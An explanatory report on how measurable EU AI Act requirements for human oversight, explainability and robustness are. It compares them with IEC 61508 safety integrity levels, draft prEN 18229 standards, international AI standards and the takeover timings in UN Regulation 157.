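# Standards for human oversight, explainability and robustness of AI: what can be measured and what is still missing

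## What a measurable safety requirement looks like

Laws and technical standards require human oversight, explainability and robustness of artificial intelligence (AI) systems in settings where a mistake can hurt someone, such as hospitals, hiring, policing and road traffic. Human oversight means the arrangements that let a person, the overseer, monitor an AI system and disregard, override, reverse or stop what it does. Explainability is the degree to which someone can give the reasons for a system's output in a form that a stated audience can use. Robustness is the degree to which a system keeps a stated level of performance under stated changes in its inputs or surroundings. Engineers call such a change a perturbation, whether it is accidental (fog on a lens) or deliberate (a sticker designed to fool a camera).

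The European Union's AI Act of 2024 makes forms of human oversight, explainability and robustness a condition for selling "high-risk" AI systems in the EU. Its method comes from product safety law, under which a manufacturer shows that a product such as a toy or a lift meets certain requirements before it goes on sale. This method depends on requirements that an engineer can check, and people disagree about whether these three can be made checkable.

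### A machine stop that passes or fails

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electrical, electronic and programmable systems that keep equipment from injuring people. It grades each safety function, a single protective action such as cutting the power to a blade when someone opens the guard, by how rarely it fails dangerously. The International Electrotechnical Commission set out four "safety integrity levels" in a draft of the standard's first part (IEC, 1997). For functions that work continuously or on frequent demand, each level is a range for the probability of a dangerous failure per hour. *Machine Safety*, a university course text (Lundteigen, 2026), gives the same ranges for levels 1 to 3 in IEC 62061, the version of the standard for machinery, which does not allow level 4.

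| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Expected dangerous failures a year across 5,000 machines, each running 4,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to under 10⁻⁵ | 20 to 200 |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to under 10⁻⁶ | 2 to 20 |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to under 10⁻⁷ | 0.2 to 2 |
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to under 10⁻⁸ | 0.02 to 0.2 |

The right-hand column is calculated for an invented fleet of 5,000 machines, each running 4,000 hours a year, for a total of 20 million hours. Suppose each machine's stop fails dangerously 5 × 10⁻⁸ times an hour, which puts it in level 3. One machine running non-stop would have such a failure about once every 2,300 years. Across the fleet, 20 million hours times 5 × 10⁻⁸ gives about one failure a year.

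IEC explains how that failure rate relates to injuries in a text that the controls manufacturer Omron reproduces in *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* The hazard rate is the rate at which a specified hazard will occur. For a function in continuous or frequent use, it equals the rate of dangerous failure. For a function that rarely has to act, it is the demand rate multiplied by the probability of failure on demand. If a protection system has to act once in ten years and fails one time in a thousand, the hazard occurs once in 10,000 years. In both cases the designer has to reduce the hazard rate until the risk is tolerable for the application.

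IEC 61508 leaves the choice of level for a given application to a risk assessment, and Lundteigen works through one for a circular saw behind a door. When the operator opens the door, a switch detects it and a contactor (a heavy-duty relay) cuts the motor's power. The designer scores the severity of the hazard at 4, the top score, because the blade can kill or sever an arm. Frequency of exposure scores 4, the likelihood of the hazardous event 3 and the difficulty of avoiding harm 3. These three scores add up to 10. For a severity of 4 and a sum of 10, the matrix in IEC 62061 requires level 2.

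Certificates for switches and contactors state the number of cycles after which a tenth of a batch has failed dangerously, here 20 million for the switch and 2 million for the contactor. Lundteigen assumes a door that opens once a minute for 16 hours a day, or 350,400 times a year, and gets 2 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures an hour for the switch and 2 × 10⁻⁶ for the contactor. Built-in diagnostics catch 60% of the switch's dangerous failures and 75% of the contactor's, which leaves 8 × 10⁻⁸ and 5 × 10⁻⁷ an hour. With a second contactor as backup, and an allowance of 10% for faults that disable both contactors at once, the rate for the whole function is 1.32 × 10⁻⁷ an hour. Level 2 requires less than 10⁻⁶, so the stop passes.

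A single contactor would also have met the failure-rate requirement, at 5.8 × 10⁻⁷. The second is there because IEC 62061 separately requires redundancy for this kind of component at level 2, so even machine safety does not rely on the failure rate alone. IEC's 1997 draft accepts that engineers can predict reliability only for hardware, and leaves design and software faults to "qualitative techniques and judgements". It sets 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures an hour as the lowest rate that relatively complex systems can achieve. *Control systems*, from the British safety regulator HSE, also treats that as the lowest rate anyone may claim.

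A contactor wears out, and engineers can predict when from tests on other contactors. A software error is present in every copy from the first day and causes harm whenever an input triggers it. The mistakes of a trained AI model are much more like software errors than like wear, so they belong to the part of functional safety that was never fully expressed in numbers.

### Four things a checkable requirement needs

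The saw's requirement is checkable because it has a measured quantity (dangerous failures per hour), a test method (cycle tests on components, a published formula and a calculation that a second engineer can repeat), a pass mark (the upper edge of level 2) and a link to harm (from the failure rate, through the hazard rate, to the severed arm). Without a pass mark, the manufacturer can report any failure rate and still comply. Without an agreed method, two laboratories will report different numbers for the same saw. A requirement with no link to harm is more misleading, because products can pass it for years without any reduction in injuries.

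Under the IEC definition that Omron reprints in *What Is A Safety Integrity Level (SIL)?*, a level also applies to a safety function, never to a whole system. An engineer can therefore grade the saw's door stop but not the saw as a whole. AI law requires robustness and oversight of entire systems, so someone has to break those requirements down before any of the four parts can apply to them.

### Pinning down the three properties

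People use the phrase "human in the loop" for oversight arrangements that have little in common. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) proposes sorting them by the person's causal role in the decision. In some arrangements, a person must approve each decision, and without that approval the process yields none. In others, a person supervises and can prevent or change an output that would otherwise take effect. On a well-known scale of automation, the division falls between level 5, where the computer acts if the human approves, and level 6, where the human has a limited time to veto. Baum and Laux regard this as a change in kind, although the scale treats it as one more step.

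One person can be both a gate and a switch. In Baum and Laux's example of an automated car, the driver has to confirm lane changes (a gate) and may override the choice of route (a switch). Emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to intervene, so a human can only adjust its settings beforehand. Baum and Laux classify the oversight that the AI Act demands as a switch, and they add that the law is satisfied only if the overseer also has the information, ability and authority to intervene.

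The distinction changes what a tester would measure. With an approver, the tester can plant wrong outputs among correct ones and count how many wrong outputs the person rejects (the catch rate) and how many correct ones (the false override rate). With a supervisor, the tester would also measure time, because a correct veto has no effect after the deadline. Supervision is also harder to observe. Baum and Laux point out that watching closely and rightly doing nothing makes no causal difference to the output. So while the system is right, its output records look the same whether the overseer is alert or asleep, and the tester needs real or planted errors to tell the difference.

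*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) reports that the technical report on neural networks which Europe has adopted from the international standards bodies describes robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances, which no laboratory can test. The paper narrows the requirement by asking what has to stay stable, and against which changes. What has to stay stable depends on which kind of error does more harm. A filter that selects videos for children should almost never let a harmful one through, even if it discards many good ones. A shoplifting detector may raise false alarms as long as it finds most of the thieves. The relevant changes depend on where the system is used. A program that reads CT scans has to cope with different scanner models, patient sizes and radiation doses. Deliberate attacks are a serious concern for a self-driving car but may be irrelevant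 to an epidemiologist's forecast.

An invented example of a measurable robustness requirement for a tumour-detection program might be that, on images from any of five named scanners and at radiation doses down to half the usual level, the program still finds at least 92% of the tumours it finds under standard conditions. This requirement has a measured quantity, a method that others could repeat, and a pass mark. It is not yet linked to harm, because it doesn't show whether patients fare acceptably at 92% or badly at 88%.

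Explainability depends on its audience. A loan applicant wants to know what to change before applying again, a loan officer wants to know whether to trust this particular score, and an auditor wants to know whether the model relies on something unlawful. There are two different things to measure. The first is faithfulness, or how far the explanation reflects what determined the output. A tester can look for this in the model, and even a clear and persuasive explanation may lack it. The second is whether people act better with the explanation than without it. Only an experiment on people can establish this, since a faithful explanation may still be of no use to its reader.

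### What the AI Act asks for

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024) covers the three properties in consecutive articles. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The accompanying instructions must state, among other things, the level of accuracy and robustness against which the provider tested the system and, where applicable, the features that help explain its output.

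Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough), interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. The article's one numerical requirement applies to systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as faces. At least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The article sets no minimum for how often they should notice a false match.

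*Article 15* of the EU AI Act requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout a system's lifecycle. Systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Cybersecurity includes defences against attacks, such as inputs crafted to make a model err, and these defences must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", according to the consultancy DATUREX's copy of the article. The second paragraph instructs the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, which amounts to an acknowledgement that lawmakers had no satisfactory ones to cite. Under the July 2026 amendments in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, Article 15 applies from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone uses in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

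"Appropriate", "effectively", "enough" and "as possible" carry no number, for good reason, since the same sentences have to fit exam grading and surgical robots. But this leaves much of the compliance check to judgement. *Article 15*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, gives assessors yes-or-no questions mostly about paperwork, such as whether robustness test reports exist. It leaves the safety questions to judgement in context, including whether the testing was thorough and whether the accuracy thresholds suit the intended use.

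The Act is closer to machine safety in how it links requirements to harm. It defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, the same two factors as in the saw's matrix, and requires providers to manage that risk. But it has no matrix or scale of levels connecting that definition to the duty to be robust. Lawmakers left that connection to technical standards.

### How a standard comes to count as law

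A harmonised standard is a European standard that the European Commission has requested and then cited in the EU's Official Journal. For AI, the Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to cover ten areas. These include human oversight and robustness but not explainability, which has to be covered under transparency and information for users. A joint committee drafts the standards, national standards bodies vote on them, and the Commission checks them against the AI Act before citing them. The Commission expected the first standards to appear in 2026.

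Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, stress that the citation is what matters legally. Until a standard is cited, it is a consensus document that anyone may ignore. Once it is cited, a provider who follows it has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must presume that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they prove otherwise. Providers may still show compliance by other means, but Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, consider that freedom largely theoretical, because the alternative costs more and because applying the standards lets providers of certain high-risk systems assess themselves instead of going to an outside body. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2016, in a case about Irish building materials, that harmonised standards form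 part of EU law.

So the content of these standards matters more than their voluntary status suggests. If an oversight standard included a catch rate and a way to test it, that rate would in practice become the legal benchmark, but a standard that required only a written oversight plan would create the same presumption of conformity. Gornet and Maxwell doubt that this presumption can work at all for protecting fundamental rights, which is part of the Act's purpose, because violations depend too much on context and need a judge to establish them. Their objection is weaker for robustness in a medical scanner than for fairness in hiring, but oversight and explanation serve both safety and fundamental rights.

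The last complication is how general a standard should be. A horizontal standard applies to all AI systems, while a sector standard covers a single use such as driving or medicine. Bisconti and Galisai argue that horizontal standards can prescribe processes and families of tests but cannot set thresholds that suit every use, because a miss rate that is acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in a diagnostic tool. They want sector profiles to set the thresholds, and Tamponi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for robustness. Machinery standards already work this way, with a few general standards supplemented by specific ones for equipment such as hydraulic presses and paper machines.

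A horizontal standard cannot set the threshold for every use, but IEC 61508 suggests that it can do more than prescribe process. IEC 61508 applies across industries, and the IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) names the development of sector standards as one of its main aims. It still provides a numerical scale, and the sector standard or the risk assessment chooses the required level. This works because a dangerous failure per hour means the same thing on a press as on a saw. A horizontal AI standard of the same kind would need a unit of robustness, or of oversight, that meant the same thing in a hospital as on a road.

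## What the AI standards written so far require

The first harmonised standard under the AI Act, EN 18286:2026, provides no such unit because it does not grade AI systems. It covers quality management, the procedures by which a company plans, checks and corrects its own work. The Commission cited it in October 2026. The law firm bulletin *Horizon Scanner* (Arthur Cox, 2026) explains that a provider who follows the standard gains a presumption of conformity with Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to run a quality management system. The presumption does not extend to human oversight (Article 14) or robustness (Article 15).

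iTeh's summary of the draft, *prEN 18286*, lists performance evaluation, reviews, audits and improvement planning, with an annex on consulting interested parties about fundamental rights. An auditor using such a standard can check whether the maker of a tumour-detection program has a procedure for testing it on new scanners, and whether staff followed it. The program might still miss a third of the tumours on one of those scanners, which would be a problem under Article 15 even if the company's quality management had no faults.

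The European Commission had considered using an existing international standard for AI management systems, ISO/IEC 42001, instead. It told the European Ombudsman in February 2026 that it had decided against this because the standard and the AI Act differ on what "risk" means and what the management system is for. International management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, which can include losing a contract. The AI Act is concerned with harm to people, so a company could manage risks to its objectives well while managing risks to people badly.

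### Five parts, and an older numbering

Most requirements for the three properties belong to a separate series called the AI trustworthiness framework, prEN 18229 ("prEN" marks a draft European standard). JTC 21, the joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, is writing it in five parts, on logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

Older pages number the series in two parts, which makes it easy to misread. The Serbian standards institute, ISS, lists a Part 1 that covers logging, transparency and human oversight together, in a project whose comment period closed in November 2024. The German engineering association VDE uses the same numbering, in which Part 2 covered accuracy and robustness. In the catalogue of the German standards institute, DIN, the entry *AI trustworthiness framework* is only partly updated. It still gives Part 2 the title "Accuracy and robustness", but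 the abstract is about transparency. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives Part 2 the title "Transparency". A 2025 article about "EN 18229-1" may therefore concern oversight, which is now in Part 3.

The parts are at different stages. CEN and CENELEC submitted Part 1 to public enquiry, when outsiders can comment, on 28 May 2026. DIN dates its edition of the Part 2 draft January 2027. The Part 3 draft came out on 7 August 2026, and DIN lists 7 October as the end of the enquiry but gives no result. The projects for accuracy and robustness began only on 4 August 2026, and DIN lists no draft for either. Of the three properties, robustness has the longest record of numerical testing, but it is the only one without a public European draft.

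### How the logging draft words its requirements

iTeh's *AI trustworthiness framework* reproduces much of Part 1, which shows how the series turns the Act into requirements. The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life cycle. The provider then has to choose a level of traceability that suits the intended purpose. Traceability here means that someone can later reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning.

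The provider determines what that level involves by answering a table of questions about the hazardous situations it has identified. The first question is whether any of the associated harm is irreversible. If so, the provider must keep the logs until someone can identify and attribute the harm.

Much as in the matrix for the circular saw, a property of the hazard determines how strict the requirement is. But the saw's matrix gives a level with a failure rate attached, whereas this row gives a retention period that the provider has to estimate. The estimate may be easy for a machine that injures someone immediately. For a hiring tool, it is hard to say when the period would end, because an applicant who is wrongly rejected may never find out. The hiring example is relevant because the draft's definition of harm includes interference with fundamental rights as well as injury.

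Logs also help test oversight. If they record both the system's output and the person's final decision, an outsider can calculate how often overseers override the system. Calculating a catch rate also requires someone to establish which outputs were wrong. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, the draft has a clause on recording who took part in the review.

### What the oversight draft covers

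DIN sells the draft of Part 3 for €105.20 or more and publishes its contents list. The headings in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) show which subjects the draft covers, but not how strict its requirements are. The main clause is about thirteen pages long.

The draft places oversight within risk management. The provider identifies risk scenarios, and the next heading is "Reaction timeframe". This heading is the most promising for measurement, because time is easy to measure. In an invented example, an AI system adjusts an infusion pump, and a wrong dose starts to do damage after ten minutes. The alarm sounds after one minute, a nurse needs four minutes to reach the bed and one more to stop the pump. The whole response takes six minutes, so the patient is safe. A tester could time this on a real ward. The result would depend on whether the test took place at night and on how many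 other alarms were sounding, and the draft does have a heading for "Overload and conflict". It is unclear from the headings whether the provider must measure the response or only describe it.

Another heading in the draft covers cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. Baum and Laux's example of emergency braking is one such case, since no driver can veto it in time. It is useful that the draft addresses these cases openly, but how strict it is depends on what it requires of the provider. A clause that required the provider to prove the automatic function safer would be much stricter than one that required a written explanation of why nobody can intervene.

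The draft then divides oversight measures into three categories:

- **Retrospective review.** A person examines outputs after the event. A tester would want to know what share of the wrong outputs the reviewer finds, and whether anyone can still undo them by then.
- **Alert-triggered intervention.** The system calls a person when something looks wrong. The catch rate then depends on the alarm as well as the person. If the alarm goes off for 80% of wrong outputs and the overseer corrects 90% of those, the arrangement catches 72%. Better training for the overseer could never raise it above 80%.
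- **Continuous monitoring.** A person watches the system as it runs, so the measurement has to include how long attention lasts.

None of these categories requires a person to approve every output in advance. The draft seems to reserve that for remote biometric identification, where one heading is "Technical prevention of unreviewed identification outputs". Other headings in that group cover the reviewers' independence and competency. Independence matters because the Act requires two people to confirm a match, which adds little protection if the second person simply copies the first. This structure fits Baum and Laux's reading of the law, in which oversight normally means that people can correct the system, and only occasionally that they must approve its output before it can act.

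"Testing for automation bias" is the heading closest to an experiment on people. Such a test could give overseers planted errors, give a comparable group the same cases without the system's advice, and compare how often each group gets them wrong. The draft does not seem to specify anything this detailed, since the clause and the next two headings all start on page 21, which leaves the clause less than a page. That is enough room to require a test, but hardly enough to set out the number of participants, the proportion of planted errors and the acceptable result. The clause could refer to another document for these.

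The clauses on intervention functions cover disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and moving the system to a safe state. An engineer can test these functions much like the saw's door stop, by pressing the button and checking that the system stops. Defining the safe state will often be harder than testing for it, because stopping makes a saw safe but makes a ventilator more dangerous. Oversight also depends on the overseer noticing when to press the button, which this test does not measure.

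For measures that fall to the deployer, the draft has a heading on "Limitations on residual risk", meaning the risk that remains after the protective measures. The heading could refer to a firm limit on how much of this risk a provider may leave to the hospital or employer, which would come close to a pass mark linked to harm. It could equally refer to a general instruction to keep the risk low.

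### The Commission's test for a good standard

The Commission's February 2026 reply describes the checklist it uses to decide whether a finished standard should be cited. A standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible and suitable for showing compliance "in an objectively verifiable manner". The checklist therefore calls for a test method and, in effect, a clear line between passing and failing. In February 2025 about a dozen officials applied it to all the AI drafts that existed at the time. One of the main problems they found was the level of detail of the technical requirements.

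Another criterion is that requirements should concern the design and properties of the product, not the competence or resources of a company. This makes sense for a contactor, which behaves the same way whoever buys it, but it causes problems for human oversight, because an overseer's catch rate depends on training, workload and authority, which the deployer controls. Applied strictly, the criterion would favour requirements for buttons, alarms and training material over requirements for how well people perform. A standard could avoid this by treating the catch rate of a representative group of users as a property of the product's interface, but it would then have to define that group.

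### Explainability without a part of its own

None of the five parts is devoted to explainability, which the Commission's request placed under transparency. Part 2, which covers transparency in general, is the closest European text. A clause in Part 3 on "Interpretation of outputs and interpretation tools" covers support and training material for the people assigned to oversight.

Help for a loan officer who has to interpret a score would fit under these headings, but they don't mention the applicant who wants to know what to change. No heading in Part 3 mentions faithfulness either. A provider could supply a clear interpretation tool that gives the wrong reasons, and the overseer would have no obvious way to tell.

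### The international documents

International bodies have written more about explainability, mostly as guidance. ISO/IEC TS 6254, a technical specification from 2025, describes methods of explaining AI systems and relates them to the aims of different audiences over a system's life cycle. It can help a provider choose a method but does not establish when an explanation is good enough.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published four principles of explainable AI in its 2021 report IR 8312. A system should give evidence or reasons for its outputs, its intended users should be able to understand these explanations, the explanations should correctly reflect how the system reached the output, and the system should operate only within the limits of its knowledge. The second and third principles separate an explanation's usefulness to people from its faithfulness to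 the system's process. Testers need this distinction, but the report sets no score for either principle.

IEEE 7001, published by an engineering association in 2021, comes closest to the structure of machine safety. It grades the transparency of autonomous systems from level 0 to level 5, with separate scales for groups such as users and accident investigators. For users, the lower levels require information and training material. At level 3, users can ask the system why it just did something, and at level 4 they can ask what it would do in a given situation. Level 5 requires continuous explanation adapted to the user.

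Whoever specifies the system chooses its transparency level, as with safety integrity levels. A higher transparency level means more kinds of explanation, whereas a higher safety integrity level means fewer dangerous failures. IEEE 7001 defines transparency as honest information about causes, but its scale does not measure how faithful the explanations are or whether accidents become rarer as the level rises.

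Two international texts deal with oversight. ISO/IEC TS 8200, from 2024, covers controllability, which means that a person or another outside agent can intervene in a system's operation. It describes how to observe the system's state, how to transfer control and what resources that takes, and how to verify that the arrangement works. Handover time can be measured, but a framework for all automated AI systems can't set a single limit on it, because a few seconds may be harmless in a warehouse and fatal on a motorway.

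The other is ISO/IEC 42105, which is specifically about human oversight. DIN's *Information technology* (2025) gives 16 February 2026 as the end of its enquiry, and DIN's project page lists it as a draft. Its title begins with "Guidance", and under ISO and IEC drafting rules a guidance document contains recommendations and no requirements. Even a well-chosen catch rate in it would therefore be only a recommendation.

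The most technical series of standards, ISO/IEC 24029, covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 (2021) is a report that gives an overview of methods, and Tamponi and colleagues found its definition of robustness untestable. Part 2 (2023) covers formal methods, which prove properties mathematically. DIN's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) lists a February 2026 draft of Part 3, on statistical methods.

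Suppose a tester draws foggy road images at random and the system gets every one right. After 59 images, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the error rate in such fog is below 5%. To claim that it is below 1%, the tester needs 299 images without an error. Statistical methods give the sample size for either claim, but someone still has to decide whether 5% or 1% is acceptable and which kinds of fog matter.

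The table applies the four-part test to each document. The scores for the logging draft, the NIST report and IEEE 7001 are based on the documents' contents. The other scores are based on titles, scope and headings, so "unclear" means that these do not give enough information to decide.

| Document | Status, December 2026 | Measured quantity | Test method | Pass mark | Link to harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
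| EN 18286, quality management | Cited October 2026 | None for the three properties | Audit of procedures | None for the three properties | Indirect |
| prEN 18229-1, logging | Draft | Mostly functions, not rates | Partial | Partial | Partial, through hazard questions |
| prEN 18229-2, transparency | Draft | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| prEN 18229-3, human oversight | Draft, enquiry closed | Possibly reaction time | Heading on automation bias | No heading | Partial, through risk scenarios |
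| prEN 18229-4, accuracy | Project only | None yet | None yet | None yet | None yet |
| prEN 18229-5, robustness | Project only | None yet | None yet | None yet | None yet |
| ISO/IEC 42105, oversight | Draft guidance when last listed | Unclear | Unclear | None binding | Unclear |
| ISO/IEC TS 8200, controllability | Published | Partial | Partial | None general | Unclear |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254, explainability | Published | Partial | Partial | None general | Unclear |
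| ISO/IEC 24029, robustness | Parts 1 and 2 published, Part 3 draft | Yes | Yes | None general | None general |
| NIST IR 8312, explainability | Published | No | No | No | No |
| IEEE 7001, transparency | Published | Levels 0 to 5 | Yes, for features | Chosen by the specifier | No |

The robustness part of the European series could take its methods from ISO/IEC 24029 and leave each provider to set the passing threshold through its own risk assessment. The logging and oversight parts already rely on risk management in this way. This would only partly resemble machine safety, where the designer of a saw picks a level from a scale set by others, and a competitor with the same hazard would arrive at the same level. An AI provider would choose both the scale and the threshold, so two providers of the same kind of product could set quite different thresholds and both comply.

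### Late standards and postponed duties

The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025, according to an October 2026 update of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The EU responded in July 2026 by postponing the rules for stand-alone high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. The amending regulation gives the late standards as one of the reasons.

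To speed up the drafting, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC agreed in October 2025 to have a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 finish the six most delayed drafts. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* gives the end of 2026 as the target. It also explains that a draft with a positive enquiry result can skip the formal vote, in which case the committee will deal with the comments in the next version.

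Even with these shortcuts, the new dates are tight. EN 18286 was about to enter its enquiry in October 2025 and reached the Official Journal a year later. The logging part entered its enquiry in May 2026, and iTeh expects it to be published about a year later, at the end of May 2027. At that pace, a robustness draft would have had to enter its enquiry by about December 2026 to be ready when the first high-risk rules apply. The committee might move faster, but there is a real chance that providers of hiring or credit-scoring systems will have to meet Article 15 without a harmonised standard for robustness.

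As a fallback, the Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications". In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to do so, but said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. It was considering guidance to fill the gaps. Guidance might help an engineer choose a test, but it would not give the provider a presumption of conformity.

### The dispute over who writes them

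Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman about how the standards are drafted. The Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, opened an inquiry in September 2025. The group argues that the public should know who drafts harmonised standards because the Court of Justice has ruled that they form part of EU law. It wants JTC 21 to publish its minutes and working documents, the affiliations of its experts and the clients of any consultants among them. It also claims that a few large companies dominate the work.

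Under the committee's code of conduct, participants who use information from outside the official minutes may not reveal other participants' identities or employers without consent. Working documents stay within the standards bodies. If the drafters of Part 3 discussed a minimum catch rate and dropped it, outsiders therefore cannot find out who objected or why. A provider has an interest in a requirement it can satisfy with a document, but it may also have good technical reasons to oppose a numerical minimum.

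In its reply, the Commission distinguishes drafts from finished standards. A draft has no legal effect until the Commission cites it, so the Commission argues that the minutes and drafts are not part of EU law and that there is no overriding public interest in disclosing them. It also argues that disclosure would damage the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It accepts that it must disclose standards once they have become part of EU law. The Commission describes standard-setting as a private activity and says it may not interfere in the technical content, though seven of its officials observe the committee's work.

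On industry influence, the Commission argues that the work needs people who build AI systems, and that the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups would exclude them. This is a fair objection to adopting those rules in full, but not to publishing affiliations, since an expert can declare an employer and still take part.

The Commission also cites a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts in JTC 21. This is some evidence against the charge of industry domination, though not strong evidence, because the results are on a platform that requires a login, and the Commission says it holds no official statistics and cannot see the experts' professional affiliations. A headcount also would not show who writes the text. Non-industry groups have some formal influence, since the European trade union confederation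 leads the committee's task group on inclusiveness and an association of small businesses leads the working group on risk and quality management. EU grants help pay for their standards work.

The Commission stresses the public enquiry, in which any stakeholder can comment on a draft, as the safeguard for outsiders. The acceleration measures weaken this safeguard. If the enquiry on the oversight part is positive and the vote is skipped, a hospital's objection that the automation bias test is too vague would have to wait for the next version, while the first version could already be on its way to citation.

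The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, took a middle position in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. She credited the Commission with clarifying how it monitors the work and with efforts at inclusiveness. She also pointed out that the Court has ruled only on finished standards and has left open whether the public may see agendas, minutes and lists of participants. On 27 November 2026 she asked the Commission to make this work more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her requests do not bind the Commission, which had argued in February that the standards bodies' rules of procedure were an internal matter for those bodies.

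## Sector rules that already set numbers

The European drafts leave most thresholds to each provider, but some regulators that oversee one particular use of AI have already set their own. The most detailed are for cars that drive themselves on motorways and sometimes have to hand control back to a person.

### Handing control back to the driver

An automated lane keeping system steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver does something else. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the requirements such a system must meet before an authority can approve it. The regulation took effect on 22 January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the UN Treaty Collection's *United Nations Regulation No. 157*. The first version allowed up to 60 km/h. The version in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h, provided the car can change lanes by itself when it has to make a safe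 stop.

The system must keep checking that the driver is able to take over. It needs at least two separate signs from the last 30 seconds, such as a blink, a deliberate head movement or an input to the controls. Without them, the driver counts as unavailable and the car gives a warning. If the warning continues for 15 seconds, the car issues a "transition demand", a request to take over. It also issues one if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles.

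A transition demand starts with a visual signal and a sound or vibration, and the car switches off any film or game on its own screens. Within 4 seconds, the demand must escalate and include a physical cue such as vibration. The system keeps driving in the meantime. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, no earlier than 10 seconds after the demand began unless there is a severe failure. It turns on the hazard lights and brakes to a standstill in the safest place it can reach, normally at no more than 4 m/s².

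If a driver at 130 km/h falls ill just after passing the availability check, the check can take up to 30 seconds to lapse, followed by 15 seconds of warning and 10 seconds of transition demand. The car travels about 2 km in those 55 seconds before it starts to brake. Braking at 4 m/s² takes another 9 seconds and 163 metres.

An authority can time most of this on a test track. It chooses the speeds and situations, and the pass and fail criteria come directly from the regulation's requirements, so a manufacturer can't simply tune the car to a known test. The availability check is harder to test because the manufacturer justifies its choice of signs with its own evidence, and the regulation sets no limit on how often the system may mistake a sleeping driver for an available one.

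UN Regulation 157 could set numbers because it requires little of the driver, who only has to respond when the car issues a takeover request. The times it prescribes apply to the car, and it doesn't specify what share of the system's errors a driver must catch. The drawback is that an error the system doesn't recognise triggers no request, and a driver who is watching a film is unlikely to notice it. Under UN Regulation 171 (text on EUR-Lex), by contrast, the driver stays responsible for control throughout, because the systems it covers assist the driver but never replace them.

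### How long drivers need

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies and found a mean takeover time of 2.72 seconds, so ten seconds looks generous compared with the average. Drivers were slower when they were holding a phone or looking away from the road.

An average doesn't show how long the slowest drivers take, though. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) put 26 people in a driving simulator and asked them to take over when there was no emergency. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Under Regulation 157, the car could have stopped before the slowest of them responded.

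Drivers don't always drive well as soon as they take the wheel. Merat and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering after the automation handed over. Gold and colleagues (2013), in *"Take over!"*, gave drivers either 5 or 7 seconds' notice of an obstacle. Those with less time reacted faster but generally made worse decisions, so a short takeover time doesn't necessarily indicate a good takeover.

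When the driver takes hold of the wheel in response to a demand, Regulation 157 requires the car to check that the driver is attentive, for example that they are looking at the road or the mirrors. A driver who looks up but hasn't yet understood the traffic can still pass this check. Ten seconds seems a defensible wait before the car may begin to stop, but a response within that time is therefore weak evidence that the driver is ready to drive. Most of the research also comes from simulators, where volunteers know that they can't get hurt.

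### A careful driver as the pass mark

Regulation 157 also has numbers for robustness. The system must avoid any reasonably foreseeable and preventable collision, and the regulation offers models of a "competent and careful" human driver as guidance on what is preventable. In one model, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive a risk and 0.75 seconds to start braking, then another 0.6 seconds to reach a deceleration of 0.774 g. At 130 km/h, the car covers about 42 metres before this driver starts to brake.

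For a slower car that cuts in from the next lane, the requirement is a formula. The system has to avoid the collision if the time to collision at the moment of intrusion is more than

v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where v is the speed at which the gap is closing. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² needs a distance of v²/(2 × 6) to lose that speed, and dividing by v turns the distance into a time. The remaining 0.35 seconds allow for a delay before braking. If the gap is closing at 10 m/s, the limit is 1.18 seconds, or 11.8 metres. The other car must also hold its speed, and its sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

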